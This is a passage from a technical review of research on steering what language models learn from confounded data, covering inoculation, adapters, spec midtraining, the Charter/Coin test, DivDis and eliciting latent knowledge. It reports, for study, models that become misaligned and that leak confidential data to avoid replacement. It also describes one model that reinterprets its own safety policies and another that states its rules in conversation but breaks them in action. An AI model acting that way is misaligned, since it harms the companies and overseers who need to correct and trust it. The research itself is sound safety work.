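Both methods reduced malice more than capitals, but neither separated the two cleanly. Stronger settings removed nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

The methods differed more when the model was already malicious. Grant and colleagues trained such a model further on malicious data, and steering left its score 61 points lower than training without a defence. Inoculation with three alternating prompts changed the score by less than one point compared with undefended training. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better on a moderately malicious model, but still much worse than steering.

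Overshooting may explain why steering can remove a trait. If the training answers correspond to an activation of 5 along the malicious direction and the model is already at 4, adding 3 puts it at 7. That is too malicious for the data, so training pushes the model's own activation down towards 2. The measurements are broadly consistent with this explanation. Without a defence, the gradient pushed activations further along the malicious direction. Steering reversed this push, and inoculation prompting reduced it nearly to zero. Steering can also raise the training loss, whereas an inoculation prompt lowers it. But the reversed push cannot be the whole explanation, because steering still gave some protection when the researchers removed that part of the gradient.

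### KL regularization

*KL regularization* uses a penalty instead of supplying a trait. It adds the penalty to the training loss whenever the model's predictions on neutral text move away from those of the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, multiplied by a strength that the developer chooses.

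The method's main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know what the unwanted trait is. But the penalty discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. For example, training a model to answer everything in French requires changing its answers to neutral questions, which the penalty discourages as much as misalignment. The protection may also be temporary. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that a small amount of further training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread.

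### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt works best when the model can already produce the unwanted trait on request, so it is less suited to abilities the model does not have yet and behaviour it refuses to show. Riché and colleagues avoid this limit with an *inoculation adapter*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and train without changing the model's own weights.

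The method has three steps:

1. The developer trains one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. With this adapter attached and frozen, the developer trains a second adapter on the real data, which show both traits.
3. The developer discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

In one experiment, the real data were harmful recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The researchers trained the first adapter on ordinary chat answers, unrelated to sports, that another model had rewritten to be misaligned. Across six setups, such unrelated data worked about as well as rewritten versions of the real data, so a developer could reuse one adapter for many tasks.

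The full comparison covered nine setups and models from five families, with unwanted traits such as sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment. It also included a method that deletes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. On average, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than prompting or steering did. A second version, which learns how strongly to apply the first adapter to each token, suppressed the unwanted trait more than steering did and kept about as much of the wanted one. A third version, which also adjusts the second adapter, kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning did and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as steering did.

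KL regularization did worst of the existing methods, even though the researchers picked its best penalty strength separately for each setup. The adapters had the best trade-offs on average, but results varied greatly between setups and the confidence intervals were wide. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the adapters' advantage over the best existing methods is uncertain. They also have no way to predict which version will suit a given task, so a developer would have to choose one before training or try several.

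The adapters' advantage was clearest for traits that a prompt could not produce. In one setup, the training answers were in French but enciphered. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, the third by 9 and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. An inoculation prompt could not make the model use a cipher it had never learned, and it did not stop the model from learning the cipher during training. With all three kinds of adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unenciphered French word during this training. Presumably the first adapter handled the enciphering, which left only the French for the second to learn.

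The suppressed ability was weak even after ordinary fine-tuning. The decoded French scored only a little above 0.20 for quality with 50,000 examples, and close to zero with 5,000. The experiment therefore shows that the two traits can be separated early in learning, but separating them might be harder in a model that had mastered the cipher.

### Whether the trait is absent or conditional

When every training example contains the same instruction, a model can learn to show a trait it was taught only when that instruction is present. Such a *conditional trait* seems absent in ordinary tests but returns in the right context. This is the main objection to inoculation prompting. It corresponds to a low $k$ in the formula above and affects the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one.

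*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested how much this matters by replacing inoculation prompts with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the planet Venus. If inoculation worked only by evoking the unwanted trait, these sentences should have had no effect. In five of seven setups, at least one irrelevant sentence moderately or strongly suppressed some trait. In the Spanish and capitals setup, the irrelevant sentences made the traits generalize better, and the remaining setup was inconclusive. Real inoculation prompts also weakened the wanted trait in six of the seven setups.

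Riché and Warncke then used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so the model could not rely on one fixed sentence. This usually brought back much of the wanted trait, but in most setups it brought back the unwanted one too. Each result came from a single training run on a fairly small model. They conclude that inoculation has an effect of its own when it works well, but that conditional learning accounts for part of the published results.

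By other measurements, conditional learning plays a smaller role. Wichers and colleagues estimated that $k$ was close to 1 in their experiments with traits such as playfulness. Riché and Warncke used a similar design, but one fixed prompt removed almost all of the wanted trait when the test prompts had no added instruction. Their training sets were about six times as large, which may explain some of the difference, because they also found that irrelevant prompts suppress traits more as the data grow. Grant and colleagues found that random and neutral sentences left at least 95% of the malice in place. But most of the malice that remained after inoculation or steering disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training, so some of the learning depended on context.

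The safety concern is that the unwanted trait will return when the model is used. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could pass standard tests and still give misaligned answers when prompts resembled the training context. Some of these prompts were harmless in themselves, and some even meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. In one experiment, models trained without inoculation adopted an unwanted persona in 31% of answers. Inoculation reduced this almost to zero in most runs, but restoring the training instruction raised it to nearly 100%.

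Conditional learning was weaker when the model had written its own training answers. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on false answers to trivia questions, then asked unrelated questions with the training instruction present. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the false answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. Training on the model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem too, but didn't eliminate it. Both findings are relevant to the production result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, because their training included reasoning and probably used the model's own answers.

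Other remedies for emergent misalignment can also leave it in place for some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless conversations into the insecure code training data and, in a separate test, trained on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code. In both cases, models that looked safe on standard questions gave misaligned answers more often when the prompt resembled a coding task, but in the second test this rate was only 0.41%.

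Later work has begun to explain when the trait returns. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring it back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that prepares the model for inoculation earlier in training, but every related cue it tried still increased misalignment. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, link both the leakage and the weaker wanted trait to using one prompt on all the examples.

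One possible fix is to train the model to ignore the inoculation prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested this on three models. An inoculated model answers questions without the inoculation prompt, then is trained to give the same answers with it. Gautam and Shah (2026), who worked on the project, report that this small extra step reduced conditional misalignment. Developers can easily build this training data because they know their own inoculation prompt, but they cannot list every context that might resemble the prompt.

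Adapters avoid part of the problem because no user can reattach a deleted adapter by writing a prompt. Riché and colleagues tested related prompts in three setups where inoculation prompting had left conditional traits. They found none that the plain adapter had added. The two adjustable versions left some, though weaker ones than inoculation prompting had. An automated search for other harmful triggers found nothing new in the plain version or the first adjustable one, but the researchers call this result weak evidence.

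Models may still learn some things conditionally when trained with adapters. When the first adapter carried an unrelated trait, training with it somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, as if the model had tied part of what it learned to the adapter's presence. This would be harmless for the unwanted trait, but it might partly explain why the plain adapter keeps less of the wanted one.

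### Benchmarks with a narrow wanted trait

Many experiments on emergent misalignment treat the narrow bad behaviour as the wanted trait. For instance, the model should learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Researchers usually test the wanted trait on prompts like those in training and the unwanted trait on different ones, so this choice favours any method that merely stops the model from generalising what it learns.

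Suppose ordinary fine-tuning makes a model write insecure code on 90% of coding prompts and give misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated questions. A method that halves whatever carries over beyond coding would leave insecure code at 90% and cut misaligned answers to 20%, so it would look selective even though it does not distinguish between the two traits. Now suppose the wanted trait is answering in French, and the tests measure both traits on unrelated questions. The same method would cut French answers from 90% to 45% and misaligned answers from 40% to 20%.

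Developers rarely want a model to apply what it learns only to prompts like those in training, so the second test is closer to what they need. For this reason, Riché and colleagues chose pairs in which both traits generalize, and KL regularization did badly on them.

An inoculation prompt can also seem to work because it stops nearly all learning. If the prompt requests exactly what the examples show, such as insecure code, the loss starts low and the model has almost nothing left to learn. Riché and Warncke suspect that this affected several prompts in their own replications.

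Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models kept writing insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Since the code tests resembled the training data, a method that only blocked generalization could have produced the same result. Their experiment with Spanish and capital letters is stronger evidence of selective learning, because they trained GPT-4.1 on math problems and tested both traits on general chat prompts.

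## Telling the model which concept is meant

An inoculation prompt describes an unwanted trait. Developers can also describe the concept they want, either in the training prompt or in documents that the model trains on before fine-tuning. Such a description could determine which concept the model learns even when the concepts are perfectly confounded, meaning that no training example distinguishes them.

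### Naming the concept in the prompt

The feature-strength study tried the simplest way to tell the model which concept is meant. Its usual prompt gave no hint of what the two categories were, but in the naming experiments, the researchers described one of the two features in the prompt, such as the number of specific figures in the passage, and told the model to ignore everything else about the text. They compared the results with those from a neutral prompt with the same structure.

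Naming a feature moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it in the large majority of 1,326 conditions (663 pairs, each feature named in turn). This usually happened even when the classifier had preferred the other feature, which is the case a developer cares about, although such a shift does not always change which feature the classifier prefers. Naming some of the strongest features weakened the classifiers' preference for them. Leetspeak, for example, was already so strong that it had little room to gain.

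Gradient starvation may explain why naming the concept works. A pretrained model can often follow such an instruction before any fine-tuning. If the instruction already makes the correct label likely, the training examples barely change the weights, so the model learns little about the other feature. This would also fit the results on Qwen3.6-27B, where naming worked well even for lying, because a larger model can follow harder instructions without training. The study did not test this explanation.

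Naming the intended concept barely changed the probes' results. The researchers put the instruction before the passage so the model could use it while reading, but the averaged activations hardly changed. Naming the concept seems to change which information the model uses when it answers, but to leave its representation of the passage mostly unchanged. A developer whose probe detects emotion instead of lying therefore probably can't fix the probe by adding a definition of lying to the prompt.

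### Focus instruction tuning

A model may not follow such an instruction reliably without training. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) trained models to do so using a method they call focus instruction tuning, described in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. Most training examples come with an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore one, or do both, and the target label depends on the instruction. In the code example, the targets in the conflict cells would be as follows.

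| Instruction | Spanish essay | English program |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prose | Code |
| Focus on whether the passage is code | Prose | Code |
| Ignore the language | Prose | Code |
| Focus on the language | Code | Prose |

The last row deliberately trains the model to use the correlated concept on request, so that the instruction decides which concept it uses.

In one experiment, the models classified how two sentences were logically related, and the correlated concept was the genre of the text. Lamb and colleagues associated each of three genres (government documents, fiction and travel writing) with one label. After training, the models followed the instructions with high accuracy, whether the genre matched the correct label in 10% or 90% of the test examples. On three genres absent from training, accuracy was over 80% when the instruction was to focus on the logical relation or ignore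 the genre. It was low when the instruction was to focus on the new genres, but the models had no information about which label each one stood for.

A second experiment tested unseen features instead of unseen values. It used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, such as whether a man or a woman asked the technical question at an engineering interview. Training covered six kinds of social bias, and the test added three more. The models followed instructions on the new kinds about as well as on the trained ones, so they had apparently learned something general about ignoring a feature. But all nine features were social biases in the same style of question, so it is unclear whether these models could also ignore a confident tone.

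The method does not solve perfect confounding, because it needs examples from the conflict cells. In the genre experiment, every genre appeared equally often with each of the three labels, so relying on genre would have helped little in ordinary training on the same sentences with their correct labels. The method's large advantage over the main trained baseline is also less impressive than it looks, because that baseline was trained on the same mixture of targets without the instructions, which were the only indication of which target applied.

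The method gives developers a control they can use after training, including for some features that nobody prepared for. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference to accuracy. Lamb and colleagues also report that the models kept their general abilities, since accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by at most 0.8 points. But the models scored only about 30% on that test beforehand, when guessing gives 25%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

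### Model spec midtraining

A prompt has room for a short description, but some developers have written long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They generate varied synthetic documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it, and train the model on these as ordinary text. They then fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

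Their first experiment is an example of perfect confounding. The fine-tuning data are chat transcripts that express preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could hold these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

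The two models generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable items in areas that the transcripts never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models that were trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed these values less, which suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the transcripts.

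The second experiment tested safety. A model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec's guidance on such situations explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Fine-tuning used only short conversations in which the model behaves as the spec intends.

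| Rate of harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither stage alone came close to this result. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to perform comparably. This advantage may shrink with more fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on enough conversations with written reasoning brought harmful actions close to zero without midtraining.

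This experiment is less relevant to separating two correlated concepts, because the spec addresses self-preservation directly. It mostly tests whether guidance carries over from documents and simple conversations to a harder setting. A related comparison by Li and colleagues is more informative about the effect of giving reasons. They started from a spec with five bare rules, then either explained the values behind the rules or added more detailed rules at the same length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action. Explanations cut the rate of this reasoning from 20% to 2%, and extra rules cut it to 12%.

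### The Charter and Coin experiment

In these experiments, the fine-tuning data never contradicted the documents. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when some of it does, using an invented shipping world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can follow either of two motives, called the Charter and Coin. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with three further rules to break ties. None of these rules involves cost. Under Coin, the clerk picks the crew with the lowest total price.

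One of the fine-tuning examples shows how the two can agree. A run needs 3 sailors for 5 days and has a difficulty of 4. Only one of the five crews, Kest, has a skill rating of at least 4, so the Charter requires Kest. Kest charges a fee of 40 coins, 20 coins per sailor per day and 65 coins for its specialty:

$$40 + 20\times3\times5 + 65 = 405.$$

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510 coins, so Coin picks Kest too. If Kest's fee were 240 coins instead of 40, its total would be 605. The Charter would still require Kest, but Coin would pick Uvara, making this a conflict example.

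Baines and colleagues midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks who follow the Charter. They trained a second copy on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control on unrelated text. All three then received the same general instruction training and 8,192 assignment examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. In other runs, they replaced 164 of these examples, or 2%, with examples in which the motives conflict and the answer always follows the same one. The table shows how often each model followed the Charter in new conflict cases.

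| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour Coin | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the model's behavior depended largely on the documents. After 164 examples that contradicted the Charter were added, the Charter model mostly chose the cheapest crew. More documents did little to prevent this. A model midtrained on a billion tokens still followed the Charter only 17% of the time after the same change.

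The Coin model's preference did not quite reverse, although the paper describes the effect as a reversal in both directions. After 164 examples favouring the Charter, the model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the Charter's crew 38% of the time. The remaining answers chose another crew or were unreadable.

The Charter model also became more sensitive to price after fine-tuning with the 164 Coin examples. On average, the Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew, and the researchers varied this ratio. After purely ambiguous fine-tuning, the model kept choosing the Charter's crew as it became more expensive. After fine-tuning with the Coin examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose.

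The change did not show up in conversation. Baines and colleagues quizzed both Charter models on the Charter's rules, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas between following a rule and saving money. The two models gave nearly the same answers, although one followed the Charter in 90% of actual assignments and the other in 13%.

### Why so few examples were enough

The contrary evidence was stronger than the figure of 2% suggests. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so every example that distinguished them favoured Coin. If, for example, a clerk with the Charter motive picks the cheapest crew in 10% of conflict cases and a clerk with the Coin motive picks it in 90%, each conflict example favours Coin by a factor of 9, and all 164 together favour it by $9^{164}$, or about $10^{156}$. Training is not exact Bayesian inference, but the loss pushes in the same direction,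 and hardly any prior belief could outweigh this much evidence. The result also fits the feature-strength study's finding that the number of counterexamples matters and their share does not.

In another test, 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured Coin and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the documents' effect disappeared. This also follows from the loss, because if half of the conflict examples favour each motive and nothing else distinguishes them, the loss on those examples is lowest when the model follows each motive half the time.

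So the experiment is weak evidence that midtraining is unusually fragile. It is better evidence that a few conflict examples can greatly change a model's behaviour, including in the direction the developer wants. In the control model, 164 examples raised Charter-following from 37% to 77% without any documents about the Charter. In the smaller Gemma 3 27B, they raised it from 43% to 85%, while 190 million tokens of documents with ambiguous examples reached only 75%. A developer who can produce a few hundred reliable conflict examples should probably do that before writing a large set of documents.

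Naming the motive was a poor substitute for either. Reminding Charter-midtrained versions of Gemma 3 27B at test time to follow the Charter, by name only, hardly changed their behaviour. Their behaviour improved when the prompt contained the full list of rules. Adding phrases about the Charter to the answers in the fine-tuning examples also had no strong effect, at least in Gemma 3 12B. These results look less encouraging than those of the naming experiments with classifiers, but the tasks are very different. The description "text with many figures" defines the whole concept, whereas the name "Charter" helps only if the model can recall seven rules and apply them in order.

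### Rules that the examples never demonstrate

Developers also hope documents can cover behaviour they can't demonstrate. Two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers, never affected the choice in the fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues tested whether models would follow these two rules anyway by fine-tuning them on examples that always favoured the Charter over Coin.

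The control learned the five demonstrated rules as well as the Charter model did. On the two undemonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the Charter documents and 19% with unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents improved performance on these two rules, but even GLM-4.5-Air still broke them about half the time, so neither model learned them reliably.

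Midtraining seems to work partly by showing the model what to do, and explanation alone has a smaller effect. About half of the midtraining documents worked through a concrete case, and the rest discussed the Charter in general terms. When the researchers replaced worked cases of the two undemonstrated rules with general discussion of the same length, the gain shrank in both models. After midtraining on documents with no worked cases and fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, Gemma 3 12B followed the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% with unrelated text.

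A second invented setting gave a worse result. Baines and colleagues made up a programming language, "Python 4", and fine-tuned models on programs that used only four of its eight unusual rules. To the researchers' surprise, the models followed the other four rules less as fine-tuning continued. In GLM-4.5-Air, the rate fell from 75% to 50% after 1,024 training examples, and in a 12-billion-parameter model it fell from 48% to 9%. One possible reason is that a thousand programs without capitalized "AND" or underscores in large numbers are evidence that Python 4 code does not contain them. Leaving a behaviour out of the examples may therefore train the model against it, even if no example contradicts it.

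### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

The effect of the documents also depends on the kind of training that follows. Another experiment used a different model, Gemma 4 26B, and replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the model answered without written reasoning, the Charter documents raised Charter-following by only 8 percentage points over the control. With supervised examples, the gain was 34 points according to the paper's text and 20 in its full results. After reinforcement learning, every version chose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases, whichever documents it had been trained on.

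When the model reasoned in writing, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or disregarded them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similar loss in a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics and coding, but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour still did best and the copy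 trained on bad behaviour did worst. On most chat tests, the good and bad documents led to similar behaviour, and on one test the bad documents led to better behaviour. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which supplied these documents, had found that their benefits persisted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Both findings can hold if reasoning training erases more of the benefit than those methods do, or if the effect never generalized far beyond situations like those in the documents. OpenAI used fiction and articles about AI systems in general rather than a spec for the model itself, so its result is only indirect evidence about model spec midtraining.

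### Comparing the two midtraining papers

Both papers find that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They differ on how dependable the effect is, starting with the cheese experiment, which Baines and colleagues repeated on six models.

Documents about American culture could make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learns from the cheese transcripts. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated

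$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{transcripts}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value after each kind of training. Suppose the score is 0.30 with neither, 0.35 with only the transcripts and 0.50 with only the documents. If the two effects simply add up, the score with both will be 0.55 and the expression will be zero. If the score is 0.75, the expression is 0.20, and the documents have changed how the model generalizes from cheese.

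Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. One model's results could not reliably be used to predict another's. Mistral Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.20) and none for American values, while Llama had the largest for American values (0.16) and none for affordability. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the data, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs on one model. The original result may well be right for that model but not hold for most others.

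The Charter experiment supports the same idea more strongly. Before the assignment examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter in 33% of conflict cases with the Charter documents and 16% with unrelated text. The same calculation gives $90 - 37 - 33 + 16 = 36$ percentage points. This figure is rough because many of the earlier answers were unreadable, but the answer format alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

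Baines and colleagues also repeated the email agent experiment and confirmed the main result. The released version of Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 3% of the time, and a version they trained themselves did so 6% of the time. They then replaced some of the fine-tuning conversations with ones that contradict the spec.

| Share of contradicting conversations, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions with midtraining | Harmful actions without midtraining |
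|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

With 20% contradicting data, the midtrained model's rate of harmful actions reached 67%, the same as the original model's before either stage. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80% contradicting data. The paper by Li and colleagues shows a flatter curve for Qwen2.5-32B, but that curve starts at about 50% harmful actions with no contradicting data, while the paper's main result for the same training is 5%. A model that starts near its original rate has little room to get worse, so the steeper curve is probably the better guide.

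Midtraining did more here than in the shipping task. With 2% contradicting data, it still roughly halved the rate of harmful actions, whereas the Charter documents left only an 8-point advantage over the control. In the shipping task, all the examples that distinguished the motives favoured the wrong one, but here the other 98% of the conversations demonstrated the spec and so counted against the contradicting ones. Midtraining may therefore still help despite some bad examples if the developer can also supply good ones that distinguish the concepts.

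Most of the stress test's results come from one training run each, its main task is artificial, and AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. Gemma 3 4B did not respond to the documents at any dose, so the effect also requires a sufficiently capable model. But the shipping task resembles a common problem with human feedback. Suppose honesty and agreement coincide in all pairs except the few where the user is wrong, and raters favour agreement in those. Every example that distinguishes the two concepts would then contradict documents about honesty, just as every distinguishing example contradicted the Charter documents.

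## When the labels cannot tell the concepts apart

Labels can fail to separate two concepts for two reasons. First, the training set may contain no conflict examples, even though anyone could label one correctly. For example, a developer who has only Spanish programs and English essays can still see that a Spanish essay is prose. Second, a judge who cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good may label conflict examples wrongly. A few well-chosen labels can fix the first problem but not the second.

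### Training classifiers to disagree

Several rules fit perfectly confounded data equally well, and ordinary training learns one of them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed learning several rules at once and letting the developer choose. The method, DivDis, needs a labelled training set and a pool of unlabelled examples, including some where the concepts conflict.

The network has a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads. Each head learns to label the training data correctly. On the unlabelled pool, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence by minimizing their mutual information. For heads $i$ and $j$ with predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$, this is

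$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} P(\hat y_i = a, \hat y_j = b)\,\log\frac{P(\hat y_i = a, \hat y_j = b)}{P(\hat y_i = a)\,P(\hat y_j = b)}.$$

Suppose the pool has equal numbers of Spanish programs, English programs, Spanish essays and English essays. If both heads classify by language, they always agree, and the mutual information between their answers is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If one classifies by language and the other by whether the text is code, all four combinations of answers are equally common and the mutual information is zero. Always giving the opposite answer to the language head would also give 0.69, so a head can't lower the mutual information by inverting another head's rule. Another term stops a head from giving the whole pool the same label.

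To choose a head, the developer ranks the pool by how much the heads disagree, has someone label the top few examples, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. In this example, labeling one Spanish essay would be enough.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with 16 such labels on versions of Waterbirds and MultiNLI from which they had removed every conflict example. The table gives accuracy in the worst cell.

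| | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 71.5% |

The older methods could not succeed here without conflict examples in the training data. In a fairer comparison, two simpler methods were given labelled examples from the pool, but even with 128 they did worse than DivDis with 4.

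The method weakens as the number of confounded concepts grows. In one test, each example combined four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for the easiest picture, a handwritten digit, was 99% accurate. The best head for the hardest, a photograph, was 53% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and 69% for direct training.

The results also depend on the unlabelled pool. If 90% of it comes from the agreeing cells, a head that classifies by code and one that classifies by language agree on 90% of the passages, and their mutual information is 0.37. The penalty then keeps pushing the heads apart, perhaps away from both concepts. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with a similar method and found that the performance of both depended heavily on how the two concepts were correlated in the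 unlabelled data, and that neither was best for every pool.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning is an older method for choosing which examples to label when only a few can be labelled. A model trains on a few labelled examples, a person labels the examples the model is least confident about, and the model trains again. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) asked whether this method would pick out conflict examples without anyone naming the correlated concept.

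On Waterbirds, where 5% of the birds had mismatched scenery, the pretrained model selected mismatched birds for labeling far more often than chance would predict. Its final accuracy was 11 points higher than with randomly chosen examples, and 25 points higher on the mismatched birds. It also needed only a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of random selection. The gains were much smaller on Amazon reviews, at about 1 point on average and 2.5 points for the reviewers on whom the model did worst.

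Models without pretraining gained nothing or got worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already represents both the bird and the scenery, so a mismatch between them makes its predictions less certain. Their linear classifiers did separate the four combinations much better in the pretrained model's activations.

Using low confidence to choose which examples to label may work poorly when one concept is much stronger than the other. A probe that relies on language can be almost as confident about a Spanish essay as about a Spanish program, in which case the essay would not be selected. Choosing examples on which the heads disagree avoids this problem if training has made the heads use different concepts.

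### A few labels or a good question for a language model

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of multiple heads to reward models. Adding 100 heads to a model with 2 billion parameters made it only 0.03% larger. Given a few labelled preference pairs from a new user or task, the method weights each head in proportion to $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of pairs the head gets wrong. A head with one mistake therefore counts about 20 times as much as a head with four.

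On RewardBench, the original reward model scored 88.4%. The heads scored 87.1% with equal weights, 88.5% after five labelled pairs from each test distribution and 89.7% after ten. The best possible weights, found using the test answers, gave 93.1%, so ten pairs were not enough to make full use of the differences between the heads. On toxic comments and Amazon reviews, reweighting did not help, possibly because no combination of heads captured the right behaviour.

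This is weaker evidence about perfect confounding than the DivDis results. The heads differ only by chance, and no penalty makes them disagree on unlabelled data, so all 100 could rely on the same correlated concept.

A language model can also ask the user what they meant. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) has a model write several candidate solutions that fit the instructions so far, then several possible questions. The method works out the answer each candidate implies for each question and picks the question that splits the candidates most evenly. With 20 candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them 10 to 10 provides 1 bit of information, and one that splits them 18 to 2 provides 0.47 bits. Asking about a Spanish program provides no information if every candidate rule labels it as code.

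In an animal-guessing game, choosing questions this way led to the right answer in fewer rounds than letting the model choose a question directly. In programming tasks, where the questions were test cases, asking four questions chosen this way led to more accurate programs. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, so current models may gain little from the extra steps, and they would still need a user who knows the answer.

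### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. The developer trains the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using labels from people who watched the video. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, people will label the diamond as safe, even if the system's internal predictions reflect the theft.

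In ordinary cases, the system can match the labels either by reporting what its own predictions imply or by predicting what people would conclude from the video. These answers differ only when the video misleads people, and then the labels match the second answer, which is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. "Knowledge" here means only the information inside the model that makes its predictions accurate.

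Truth is the intended concept and human belief is the correlated one. More labels from the same people would not help, even with DivDis. One of its heads might track the truth, but using those labels to choose a head would favor the one that tracks human belief.

### Looking for truth through consistency

If human labels are the problem, a developer might try to find the truth without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations on both and removes the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". It then trains a probe on what remains. If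 $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts, the loss is

$$\big[p_+ - (1-p_-)\big]^2 + \min(p_+,\,p_-)^2.$$

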